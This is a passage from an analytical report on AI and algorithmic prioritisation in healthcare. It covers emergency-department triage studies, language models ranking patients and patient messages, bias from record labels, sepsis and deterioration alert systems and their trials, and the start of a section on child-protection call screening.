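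The death rates are implausible too. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.32 to 0.47. An interval that narrow would require roughly 150 deaths in the Infermedica group and 370 in the Manchester group. About 6% of the Manchester patients would then have died in the emergency department, even though the selection was meant to exclude unstable patients.

Other figures are inconsistent. Reviewers checked 300 cases per group for triage errors, but the table counts errors out of 6,000. The reported error rates of 0.93% and 2.70% would be about 3 and 8 patients in 300, a difference that could easily be due to chance, yet the reported p-value is below 0.001. Satisfaction scores appear for all 18,000 patients, although only 12,800 answered the survey. The average scores are exactly 9, 8 and 7, with ranges of 8–10, 7–9 and 6–8. Within each group, the spread is almost what equal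 numbers of each score would produce, which is odd for thousands of real patients. Without the underlying data, the trial shouldn't count as evidence for or against AI triage.

Even if this design were run well, it would be hard to measure the effect on waits, because the three groups share the same doctors. If triage with Infermedica only moved its patients ahead of the others, those patients would wait less and the comparison groups would wait more, with no improvement overall. Randomly assigning each day to one triage method would largely avoid this problem.

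### What better prediction might be worth

Ashour (2026) reviewed 27 studies of digital and AI-assisted triage in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in October. Only four were similar enough to pool their results on predicting critical illness or deterioration in adults. Their combined AUC was 0.874, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. The four studies varied widely, and the review's prediction interval for a new setting was 0.80 to 0.92. In four studies that compared an AI model directly with an alternative, the model's AUC was higher by 0.065 to 0.120.

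The review also modelled the effect on 10,000 emergency visits, projecting 12 to 38 fewer missed cases of critical illness and 45 to 120 more false escalations. These projections rest on assumed thresholds and rates of illness and were not observed in a hospital. The Californian data showed 109 serious under-triages per 10,000 visits, so preventing 12 to 38 misses would remove roughly a tenth to a third of them, though the two definitions differ. The extra false escalations would be few compared with existing over-triage, but they would still delay the true cases at the front of the queue.

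With TriageGO, by contrast, the share of patients at levels 1 and 2 fell. The direction of this change can't be predicted from an AUC, because an AUC measures how well a model orders patients, not where a hospital sets the threshold. Ashour also warns that a high AUC does not show that patients have better outcomes.

### Routing patients by their need for a bed

The Mayo Clinic in Arizona used machine learning to decide which patients needed a bed. Its emergency department has an area where doctors treat patients in chairs, but doctors had been choosing patients for it case by case. Feizi and colleagues found that 72% of the patients doctors sent there ended up needing a bed.

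In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Emergency Department Vertical Patient Flow Optimization*, Hodgson, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 49,350 past visits to predict who would need a bed, then combined it with a queueing model that penalized both kinds of prediction error. The result was a simple decision tree for staff to follow. It gave priority for seated care to patients at triage levels 4 and 5, and to level-3 patients with skin, urinary or eye complaints. When the department was full, anyone in the waiting room became eligible.

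The trial compared 5,522 patients before the change with 5,493 after it. The average stay fell from 258.7 minutes to 248.0, and adjusted estimates of the reduction range from 7.5 to 11.9 minutes. Return visits within 72 hours did not increase. The trial was another before-and-after comparison, of February and early March with April, although INFORMS's *Simple Triage Protocol Cuts ER Wait Times Without Adding Beds or Staff* (2026) calls it a prospective field trial. The researchers could not adjust for the date directly because they had to keep the data anonymous.

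Unlike a better ranking, seated care adds places where doctors can treat people, so it can reduce total waiting instead of shifting it between patients. The number of patients who started in the seated area rose from 200 to 679. For those 479 extra patients to account for the whole saving, each would have to save about two hours of patients' time across the department, partly by leaving a bed free for someone else.

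The machine learning's contribution is less clear. Of the extra seated patients, 330 were at level 4, whom Hodgson and colleagues call an intuitive choice. The less obvious recommendation, to seat level-3 patients with skin, urinary or eye complaints, reached only 21 people, or 8.6% of those eligible. Most of the gain therefore probably came from a rule that a hospital could have adopted without a model.

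## Language models that rank patients and patient messages

TriageGO works from a short list of recorded details. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can also read free text, such as a doctor's note, a conversation with a nurse or a message from a patient at home.

A language model can order a queue in two ways. It can rate each case separately, for example by assigning an ESI level. Or it can read two cases at a time and choose the more urgent one, and software then combines many of these choices into a ranked list.

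Rating needs only one reading per case, but it leaves many ties, such as among the many patients at level 3. Comparing cases in pairs avoids most ties but takes far more work, because 30 cases form 435 pairs and 100 cases form 4,950. Comparison also doesn't show whether the patient at the top needs care immediately or is only the sickest of a fairly healthy group.

In *Use of a Large Language Model to Assess Clinical Acuity of Adults*, Williams, Zack and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 picked the patient with the more urgent ESI level in 89% of 10,000 pairs. The sample gave equal weight to every combination of levels, including easy ones such as level 1 against level 5. Accuracy was 83% when combinations were weighted by how often they occur in practice. For level 2 against level 3, it was 75%. The test had no pairs at the same level. GPT-4 also read notes that doctors wrote after triage,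 which may contain facts the triage nurse didn't have.

### Why good pairwise choices can make a bad list

If 100 patients are waiting and 10 are urgent, there are 900 pairs of one urgent and one non-urgent patient. One model puts nine urgent patients at the top of the list and the tenth at the very bottom. Another puts nine non-urgent patients at the top, followed by all ten urgent ones. Both models order 810 of the 900 pairs (90%) correctly.

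If staff can see 10 patients, they reach 9 of the 10 urgent patients with the first list and only 1 with the second. If they can see 30, they reach 9 with the first list and all 10 with the second. Pairwise accuracy therefore can't show which list is better unless we also know how many patients staff can see.

Pairwise choices can also contradict each other. A model might choose Ana over Ben, Ben over Cara, and Cara over Ana. No list can agree with all three choices, so the patients' places depend on how the software resolves the contradiction. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, measure this with a coefficient of consistency:

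ζ = 1 − (circular groups of three found) / (largest number possible)

Thirty patients form 4,060 groups of three, of which at most 1,120 can be circular. A model with 112 circular groups has a ζ of 0.9. A second measure, Kendall's τ, compares the lists from two runs. It is the share of pairs that appear in the same order in both lists minus the share in opposite orders.

A model can be good at avoiding contradictions but bad at producing the same list each time, or the reverse. Pokharel and colleagues tested three small open models on emergency department records. The Llama model's answers contradicted each other least but its lists changed most between runs, while the Qwen model had the most contradictions and the most stable lists. Each run used a different 40% of the possible pairs, so some of the change between lists comes from the sampling.

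The share of circular groups was about the same in small and large sets of patients. Pokharel and colleagues take this as evidence that close calls aren't the main cause of the contradictions, since a standard model of close calls predicts that the share will shrink as the list grows. But they drew the smaller sets at random from the larger ones, and a random draw leaves the expected share unchanged whatever causes the contradictions.

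Both measures are easy to check because they don't require knowing which patients were really urgent. For the same reason, they can't detect a model that is consistently wrong. For example, a model that always chose the patient whose name came first alphabetically would get perfect scores.

### Ratings of real emergency patients

The largest test on real patients covers 39,375 visits to a university hospital in Thessaloniki. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models each patient's age, symptoms and any recorded vital signs, and compared the models' ESI levels with those that doctors had assigned at the time. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

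DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 agreed most with the doctors, with kappas of 0.467 and 0.465, and GPT-5 Instant agreed least, with 0.176. Each of the seven models rated patients as more urgent, on average, than the doctors did. The doctors' ratings are not a perfect standard, so a disagreement was not always the model's mistake. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study.

Nedos and colleagues excluded answers that broke the required format, which removed 9.6% of cases for DeepSeek. A working department would still have to place those patients in the queue.

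Language models can look much better at triage on textbook cases than on real ones. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026), a model with a simple prompt reached a kappa of 0.92 on case studies from the ESI handbook but 0.56 on real hospital records. Showing the model 40 similar past cases from the hospital raised its kappa on the hospital records to 0.65, while asking it to reason step by step lowered it. The researchers argue that much of triage practice is local and unwritten, so a model can learn it only from examples.

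Hospital records are also tidier than triage, where the nurse learns about the patient one answer at a time. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on predicting the ESI level at five points during a conversation between a nurse and a patient. The best model reached a kappa of 0.295, while three clinicians reached 0.887 to 0.929 on the same conversations. A language model had written 425 of the 475 conversations, so real ones might give different results.

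The models mostly predicted the middle levels. If a department saw patients with the same rating in order of arrival, these ratings would produce a queue close to first come, first served. The patients at the extremes, for whom sorting matters most, would gain little.

### What a label in the record can do

Free text also contains details about patients that have little to do with how ill they are today. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes how researchers at its medical center tested the effect of such details on a model's choice between two patients. Jarrett and colleagues took emergency department records from Stanford and from Beth Israel Deaconess in Massachusetts, and paired patients who had looked about equally ill at first but had different outcomes. They asked three open-source models which patient was more likely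 to deteriorate and who should have priority. Without any added details, all three models performed well above chance.

The team then added details to the records and checked whether the models changed their choices. Across 221,556 comparisons and 18 kinds of detail, labeling someone a frequent visitor had one of the strongest effects, switching priority away from the patient who later got worse in up to 9.4% of comparisons. Adding a history of psychiatric emergencies also had a strong effect. Details about race, language and insurance caused no consistent harmful shift.

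The label would probably change the order of two randomly chosen patients less than 9.4% of the time. Jarrett's team matched patients on initial severity, so most pairs were close enough in priority for a small change to reverse their order. But such pairs are also the most likely to be neighbours in a ranked queue, and a reversal there matters most at the point where capacity runs out.

Some of the added details change the medical facts as well as the tone. For example, the researchers compared "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". Someone who injected heroin today is at risk of an overdose or a serious infection, which is a good reason to give the second patient higher priority. Checking the model's choice against what later happened to the patients is therefore more informative than checking only whether the choice changed.

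Other studies have found that the way patients are described affects the models' decisions. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) tests notes that doubt, blame or malign patients. One describes a man with sickle cell disease and severe pain as "narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently". *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) adds positive or negative versions of 32 descriptions to emergency visits and finds that they shift the ESI level that GPT-4o mini assigns. The medical details of the visit stay the same, so a patient could lose a place in the queue because of how an earlier doctor described them.

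Removing such descriptions before the model reads the record is not always safe, because repeated visits can be a sign of an illness doctors have missed. A hospital could instead rank its patients with and without the label, and have a nurse look at anyone the label moves below the capacity line.

### Why studies disagree about race and sex

Jarrett's result for race seems to conflict with that of Lee, Shang and colleagues, who found that sex affected models' ratings, more so in some racial groups than in others. They wrote 12 versions of each of 190 patient cases, combining two sexes with six racial categories and keeping the medical details the same. Seven models then rated the resulting 2,280 cases one at a time.

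Lee and Shang's group treats any change in the rating as bias, whether or not the new rating is more accurate, while Jarrett's group considers a shift harmful if it moves priority away from the patient who later deteriorated. A model that rates patients of one race higher for some complaints and lower for others would be biased by the first standard, but it might show no consistent harmful shift by the second, because the helpful and harmful changes could cancel out.

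Testing a model against patients' later deterioration could also reveal errors that it shares with nurses. Black patients in the Californian triage data were more likely than White patients to be under-triaged, so a model that matched nurses' levels perfectly would repeat that error. But an average can hide the harm to a patient whom the model wrongly moves down because of their race, since another patient may gain. Which test matters more depends partly on the definition of fairness.

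Lee and Shang's main finding concerns sex, while Jarrett's study found no consistent harmful shift by race, language or insurance. The two studies also used different models, so their results can both be right.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the feature that OpenAI launched in January 2026 to give health advice to the public, and found no significant effect of race or sex. In the test, 17.0% of responses for Black patients and 14.3% of those for White patients were not urgent enough. The data are compatible with anything from an 8-point advantage for Black patients to a 14-point disadvantage, so they can't rule out a serious problem.

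### Sorting an inbox

Doctors also have queues of written messages. Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, had language models sort inboxes of about 30 messages by comparing every pair and counting how often each message was judged more urgent. For real messages, the researchers inferred urgency from the clinician's reply. For instance, if the clinician told the patient to go to the emergency department, the message went into the most urgent of six levels.

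On real messages, the models chose correctly in 78% to 92% of pairs that were at least four levels apart. For pairs less than two levels apart, accuracy was 41% to 72%, where guessing would give 50%. The models therefore had the most difficulty ordering messages that were close in level, as GPT-4 did with emergency patients.

Comparing messages did not always work better than rating them. The researchers scored each sorted inbox on its first and last ten places, with a penalty for urgent messages near the bottom. Without extra training, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 0.62 when it rated messages and 0.42 when it compared them. MedGemma, a medical model, scored 0.64 for rating and 0.70 for comparing. Training MedGemma on examples of the task raised these scores to 0.66 and 0.75, which widened comparison's lead.

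Gatto and colleagues expect clinicians to answer every message within two or three working days, so their queue clears. They still warn that a low-urgency message could stay at the bottom for too long, and suggest including waiting time in the ranking, which would be an ageing rule.

*AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a much harder test, which used texts from people on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Three doctors reviewed 2,000 messages, of which 165 (8.25%) described something hazardous, such as a mental health crisis or a problem in pregnancy. None of the tools tested, alone or combined, reached both 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity.

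One screen met a looser target, which required high sensitivity but allowed many false alarms because clinicians would review every flagged message. This screen was a simple statistical model based on word frequencies, not a language model. Its sensitivity was 0.855, and for every 1,000 messages, it flagged 729 and missed 12 hazards.

The screen is of little use for ordering a queue. About 70.5 of the 729 flagged messages (9.7%) were hazardous, compared with 12 of the 271 others (4.4%). A clinician who reads only flagged messages will find a hazard in about one in ten, compared with one in twelve when reading all messages in order of arrival.

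The language models had the opposite weakness, missing most of the hazards even though they were instructed to err on the side of escalation. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 30%, GPT-5.5 caught 32% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 2%. But 17.4% of the messages that GPT-5.5 flagged were hazardous, a far higher share than among those the screen flagged.

Basu and colleagues also counted how many of 13 tools flagged each message. They used the count to decide which messages a clinician should review, but it could also serve as a priority score. Hazards made up 25% of the messages flagged by seven or more tools, 13% of those flagged by four to six, 6% of those flagged by two or three, and 4% of those flagged by one or none.

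From these counts, it is possible to estimate how many hazardous messages staff would reach out of the 82.5 in every 1,000, if they read messages within each group in order of arrival:

| Order of reading | Staff read 300 | Staff read 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 25 | 66 |
| Messages flagged by the screen first | 29 | 74 |
| Messages flagged by GPT-5.5 first | 36 | 69 |
| Messages with the most flags first | 42 | 73 |

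When staff can read 300 messages, GPT-5.5 helps more than the screen, even though GPT-5.5 misses two thirds of the hazards. The screen flags more than twice as many messages as staff can read, so arrival time mostly decides which flagged messages they read. When staff can read 800, the screen does slightly better than the other options because of its high sensitivity.

Part of the screen's disadvantage comes from turning its score into a yes or no. Sorting by the score itself would put about 34 hazardous messages in the first 300, close to GPT-5.5's 36. The language models returned only a yes or no in this study, so their flagged messages can't be sorted further. Asking the models for a probability might improve the order.

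Performance on invented messages was again a poor predictor of performance on real ones. Claude caught 81.5% of the hazards in 41 scenarios that doctors wrote, and all of them when it was also given similar labelled examples. On the real messages, adding examples lowered its sensitivity from 29.7% to 21.8%. Basu and colleagues suggest that their collection of 1,280 examples was too small for the informal language of the real messages. The examples also made Claude flag fewer messages of every kind, so some of the lost sensitivity reflects a stricter threshold rather than a weaker ability to tell hazardous messages from others.

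### Advice that keeps people out of the queue

A language model can affect who gets care before patients reach a hospital's queue. If someone with an emergency gets advice from ChatGPT Health to see a doctor in a day or two, they may never join the emergency queue, and the hospital's waiting times won't include the delay.

Ramaswamy and colleagues found that this happened in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, or 52%. The 64 responses came from only two scenarios, a severe asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The system made no such errors in a further test of 128 responses to well-known emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis. Its advice in borderline cases changed more often when the prompt mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms.

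OpenAI told Digital Health News that the study does not reflect how people typically use the product (*ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*). The prompt did force the system to pick one of four urgency levels, whereas a real user could get more qualified advice or answer follow-up questions. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the system misjudges emergencies in general. The asthma result is harder to dismiss, because 28 of 32 responses recommended waiting when the patient needed emergency care.

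## Sepsis and deterioration alerts

Software that monitors hospital ward patients for deterioration sorts them into a queue with two classes. It calculates a risk score for each patient and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Staff should check on patients with an alert immediately, while everyone else waits for the next routine check, whether their score is one point below the threshold or close to zero.

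Many of these alerts are for sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Each hour's delay in treatment is linked with a 4% increase in deaths, according to research cited by Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

### From vital signs to treatment

*Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (2021) is the protocol for SCREEN, a large trial of a sepsis alert in Saudi Arabia. The alert uses a simple score, qSOFA, which counts three warning signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. A nurse measures these and enters them in the electronic record. If at least two appear within 12 hours, the software notifies the bedside nurse, the ward's charge nurse and the medical team. The bedside nurse and a physician must acknowledge the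 alert. They then assess the patient and decide whether to order tests, fluids or antibiotics.

An alert helps the patient only if every step works, from taking measurements to starting treatment. If nobody has counted the patient's breaths since the morning, the software can't detect that breathing has become faster. If the physician acknowledges the alert but is busy with someone else, the alert doesn't speed up treatment.

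Machine-learning systems replace the count of warning signs with a score based on many more details. The best-known is the Epic Sepsis Model, from Epic, whose electronic record many US hospitals use. It scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses its own threshold for alerts. A score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk of sepsis.

### Two thresholds with the same nursing time

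Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 of the Epic model without showing staff the scores during 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. Sepsis developed in 2.9% of visits. At a threshold of 9, the model flagged 21.2% of visits and found 82.4% of the sepsis cases. At a stricter threshold that found 60% of cases, one in five flagged patients had sepsis.

Suppose an admissions ward receives 1,000 patients with the same rates. A bedside check takes 15 minutes and always detects sepsis when it is present. Each flagged patient triggers one alert. Nurses answer alerts in the order they arrive and use any remaining time to check randomly chosen patients without an alert.

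| Per 1,000 patients | Threshold of 9 | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with an alert | 212 | 88 |
| Alerts per true case | 8.7 | 5 |
| Sepsis cases with no alert | 5 | 12 |
| Cases found with 30 hours for checks | 14 | 18 |
| Cases found with 53 hours for checks | 24 | 19 |

With 30 hours, nurses can make 120 checks. As in the earlier example of 100 scans, the looser threshold flags more patients than nurses can check, so they find fewer cases than they would with the stricter one. The looser threshold is better only if nurses have at least 41 hours.

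The ward could also keep the looser threshold and have nurses answer the highest scores first. With 30 hours, they would then find about 19 cases, slightly more than with either threshold alone.

A real ward would probably have more alerts than this example, because two thirds of the visits were emergency department visits that ended with the patient going home. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error flagged 35.7%.

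### Whether the Epic model warns in time

Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the first version before Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). Across 38,455 hospitalisations, the model's AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%) while sending alerts for 18% of hospitalisations, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. About 12% of patients with an alert had sepsis, compared with about 5% of those without one, so the alerts gave staff little help in deciding whom to see first.

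Some of the model's apparent performance also came from clinicians' own decisions. It used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so a doctor who had already begun treating an infection could raise the score. Dutta and colleagues report that when Kamran and colleagues counted only scores from before treatment began, the first version's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports a similar decline in accuracy, from 87% when scores from any time counted to 53% when only those from before a blood culture order did.

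Epic released version 2 in 2022, removing some of these problems and letting each hospital train the model on its own patients. Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, although more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions in 227,091 visits at four US health systems. At thresholds that found 60% of sepsis cases:

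| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, lowest to highest site | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The score needed to find 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another. A hospital that copied another hospital's threshold could get far more or far fewer alerts than it expected.

Version 2 also seems to add to what clinicians already suspect. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test clinicians often use when they suspect sepsis), the AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. For the cases it caught, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that first order.

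Dutta and colleagues likewise found no drop when they stopped counting at the first culture or antibiotic order. But when they stopped at the first lactate order, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. This could mean that the model still relies partly on clinicians' suspicion. Precision also rose, so it could also mean that the analysis covered sicker patients, who are harder to rank.

### Repeated alerts and fatigue

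Counting flagged patients understates the work for staff, because the model produces a new score every 15 minutes and the same patient can trigger many alerts. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) counted both ways at three Boston-area hospitals, using a version 2 model that had not been retrained on local patients. They found 6 false alarms for each true one when counting patients, but 24 when assessing predictions hour by hour. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to answer or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that begins within 12 hours.

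Alert fatigue is when people pay less attention to alerts because many earlier ones proved unimportant. Nurses with alert fatigue may dismiss an alert even when they have time to answer it. A false alarm therefore takes up a nurse's time and also makes the next patient's alert less likely to get a proper response.

Extra alarms can lead nurses to answer a smaller share of their alerts, which can outweigh the benefit of a more sensitive setting. In the example above, the looser threshold flags 24.2 true cases and the stricter one flags 17.6. If the share of alerts answered falls by 27% under the looser threshold, it finds no more cases than the stricter one, however much time the nurses have.

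There is some weak evidence of this loss of attention. *When the algorithm passes the test* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, which may reflect workload as well as fatigue. In *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* (2018), researchers surveyed intensive care nurses before and after their unit adjusted its alarms. The share who had seen a patient need urgent attention while nobody responded to the alarm fell from 43.9% to 25.0%. The survey was small, and nurses who knew about the project may have remembered such events differently.

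Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for several hours after the first one. This cuts the number of alerts, but a false alarm in the morning can silence a true one in the afternoon. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, muting alerts for eight hours lowered the hour-by-hour AUC from 0.62 to 0.53. That drop probably exaggerates the danger, because a nurse who checked the patient after the first alert may keep a closer watch without a second. But if the nurse dismissed the first alert without going to the bedside, muting blocks the next alert that could have prompted a check.

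### Whether alerts save lives

A model that predicts sepsis well may still not help patients. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025), a review of machine-learning warnings in emergency care, found that only 3 of 11 studies measured clinical outcomes. One was a randomised trial in Thailand, where 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% of the others.

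The best-known study of outcomes examined TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System from Johns Hopkins. TREWS sends an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction appears, which should reduce false alarms but may give clinicians less warning. The TREWS team reported that the system sent alerts for 31,591 hospital encounters, or 6.7% of the total. Clinicians evaluated 89% of these alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated, or about a third of all alerts.

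HealthDay's *Early Warning System Can Identify Sepsis Patients* (2022) describes a study by Adams and colleagues (2022) of 590,736 patients monitored by TREWS, a sepsis alert system, at five hospitals. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had an adjusted death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the rest, a relative reduction of 18.7%. Medical Xpress (2022) reports a larger difference of 4.5 points for patients the system also flagged as high risk. The researchers suggest that future systems could prioritise alerts for these patients, which would turn the alerts into a ranked queue.

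Comparing quick and slow responses to alerts can't show what would have happened without alerts. It can also mislead about the value of a quick response because, as Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out, patients whose alert waited longer may have had a smaller or overwhelmed care team.

Staffing alone can make death rates lower among sepsis patients whose alerts are answered quickly, even if answering quickly makes no difference. In a hypothetical example, 10 of every 100 flagged patients die on quiet shifts, and staff answer 90 of the 100 alerts quickly. On overloaded shifts, 20 of 100 die, and staff answer 40 quickly. Over one shift of each kind, 17 of the 130 patients with a quick answer die (13%), compared with 13 of the other 70 (19%), a gap of more than five points.

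Adams and colleagues adjusted for how ill the patients were, but in this example the patients could be equally ill on both shifts. Patients who die soon after an alert could also distort the comparison, because staff have less time to confirm their alerts. Several of the researchers had financial ties to Bayesian Health, which markets the technology. *When the algorithm passes the test* calls the study a trial, but nobody randomised the patients or the speed of the response.

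Kaiser Permanente's Advance Alert Monitor scans hospital records every hour for signs of decline. Specially trained nurses in another location review the alerts before anyone contacts the bedside team. Escobar and colleagues (2020) studied the system at 21 hospitals, comparing patients who reached the alert threshold with patients at similar risk whom the system was not monitoring. Mortality was 16% lower with the system, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital alert system identifies at-risk patients, lowers mortality, study finds*.

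This comparison is more useful than the one for TREWS because it includes patients without the system and doesn't select those who got a quick response. But it wasn't randomised, and it can't separate the effect of the software from that of the extra nurses. Kaiser Permanente (2020) credits workflow and collaboration as well as the electronic tools, and says the remote nurses spare bedside staff unnecessary interruptions.

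Their effect could be large. Suppose remote nurses reviewed the 212 alerts in the earlier example and dismissed two thirds of the false alarms and 5% of the true ones. The ward would then receive about 86 alerts, including 23 true cases. Its nurses could check them all in under 22 hours and find more cases than either threshold allowed in 30 hours. But the hospital would have to pay for extra staff, and part of the benefit might come from having any additional skilled nurse look through patients' records.

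### The randomised trials

The SCREEN trial switched on alerts in 45 wards at five hospitals between 2019 and 2021, five wards at a time and in random order. Until a ward's turn came, the software ran in the background without showing its alerts. Arabi and colleagues published the results in 2025. According to a summary in Critical Care Reviews, the trial included 60,055 patients, and 3.2% of those on wards with alerts died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% of those on wards without. After statistical adjustment, the risk of death was 15% lower with alerts (95% confidence interval, 7% to 23%).

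The two results differ because patients with alerts tended to arrive later in the trial, when the pandemic had changed who was in hospital. Of these patients, 11.8% had Covid-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others. The adjusted result implies that about 3.7% of the patients on wards with alerts would have died without the alerts. Adjustment was necessary, but the evidence that alerts saved lives depends on how well the statistical model estimated that figure.

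Nurses and physicians each acknowledged alerts for more than 70% of flagged patients on the active wards. The hospitals required a response, and there was only about one alert for every three admissions. Acknowledging an alert doesn't prove that anyone paid attention to it, but care did change. Within 12 hours, 14.4% of patients with a visible alert received intravenous fluids, compared with 6.8% of patients with a hidden alert.

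After adjustment, some outcomes were worse on wards with alerts. These wards had more "code blue" emergency calls, more patients starting dialysis and more infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, which antibiotics can bring on. But they had fewer patients who needed drugs to support their blood pressure. Because so much changed during the pandemic, it is hard to tell which of these differences the alerts caused.

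CONCERN, an early warning system from Columbia University and its partners, is designed to detect when clinicians already suspect a problem. Nurses often check a patient more frequently, or write extra comments, when something seems wrong. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* notes that colleagues rarely view these comments. The software looks for patterns in the checks and comments and gives each patient an hourly score, which the whole care team sees as green, yellow or red.

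Peter Liu reports in a JournalFeed summary that, in a cluster-randomised trial of 60,893 hospital encounters, the risk of death at any given moment was 35.6% lower with CONCERN than with usual care (95% confidence interval, 22% to 47%). This is a surprisingly large effect for a coloured display, but the trial is still stronger evidence than an accuracy test, which can't show whether telling doctors about a nurse's concern changes what they do.

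CONCERN's design also carries a risk for patients with a green score. If nurses check them less often because of the score, their records will contain fewer signs of concern, which could keep the score green. The trial's overall result suggests that any such harm was smaller than the benefit to other patients, but it doesn't rule the harm out.

### Patients who trigger no alert

The software has never properly assessed some of the patients who have no alert. Version 2 of the Epic model can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30.1% of sepsis patients met the criteria for sepsis before they had a usable score, and Wong and colleagues left them out of the accuracy figures. The threshold that detected 60% of the remaining cases therefore detected only about 42% of all cases. On the screen, a patient without a score can look the same as a patient with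 a low one.

The same threshold can also miss sepsis much more often in some groups than in others. In Tuttle and colleagues' study, it missed 65% of cases in patients under 34 and 33% in those over 69. The younger group had only 54 cases, so its figure is imprecise. The counts of missed cases may also be too low, because the studies define sepsis partly by treatment and so don't count a patient whose infection nobody treated.

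Alerts could also harm patients without sepsis by drawing nurses away from them. In the example with the looser threshold, checking the false alarms takes 47 hours. That averages less than four minutes for each of the 788 patients without an alert, which few studies could detect. But the time is lost unevenly, and a nurse who leaves for 15 minutes may miss one patient's fall or another's worsening pain.

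Nurses redistribute their attention in response to risk scores. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (2026) describes a study of CHARTwatch, a Canadian deterioration alert, in which nurses used the risk information to decide whom to monitor and which nurse should care for each patient. This may well be a better use of their time, but an alert for one patient can then change the care of patients without alerts.

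Most alert studies are poorly designed to detect harm to patients without alerts. Only one of the 10 studies in the systematic review *Sepsis Alerts in Emergency Departments* had a control group, which consisted of 300 randomly selected patients from a period when the alert did not fire. The TREWS comparison covers only patients with alerts, and the 16% reduction at Kaiser Permanente applies only to patients who reached the threshold. SCREEN and CONCERN are more informative because their main results include all patients, so harm to those without alerts would reduce the overall benefit. But an overall average can't show whether some patients were harmed while others benefited.

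A newer method compares patients whose scores fall just above and just below the alert threshold. These patients should be almost equally ill, which removes much of the bias in comparing quick with slow responses. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) used this method to study alerts from Epic's more general deterioration score. The method overstates an alert's benefit if nurses neglect patients just below the threshold to help those just above it, because that neglect widens the gap in outcomes between the two groups.

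SCREEN's hidden alerts could be used to measure the effect directly. The software ran on every ward, so researchers know which patients would have triggered an alert even where staff couldn't see it. They could compare patients who never reached the alert threshold on wards with visible alerts to their counterparts on wards with hidden alerts, adjusting for the date as in the main analysis. If the extra code blue calls came mainly from patients who never reached the threshold, that would suggest the alerts had drawn attention away from them.

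## Screening child-protection and emergency calls

If child-protection hotline staff decide not to investigate a report, usually nobody visits the family. Screening therefore determines whether a review happens at all, whereas on a hospital ward a nurse will eventually check a patient who triggers no alert.

The best-studied example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced in August 2016. The county includes Pittsburgh and has 1.2 million people.

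### From a report to an investigation

Suppose a teacher reports that a five-year-old often comes to school hungry. In the process that Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) describe in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, state staff first classify the report. The county must investigate allegations of abuse, but it can choose whether to investigate the other 85% of reports, which mostly allege neglect. A screener reviews the allegation and the family's records, then runs the tool.

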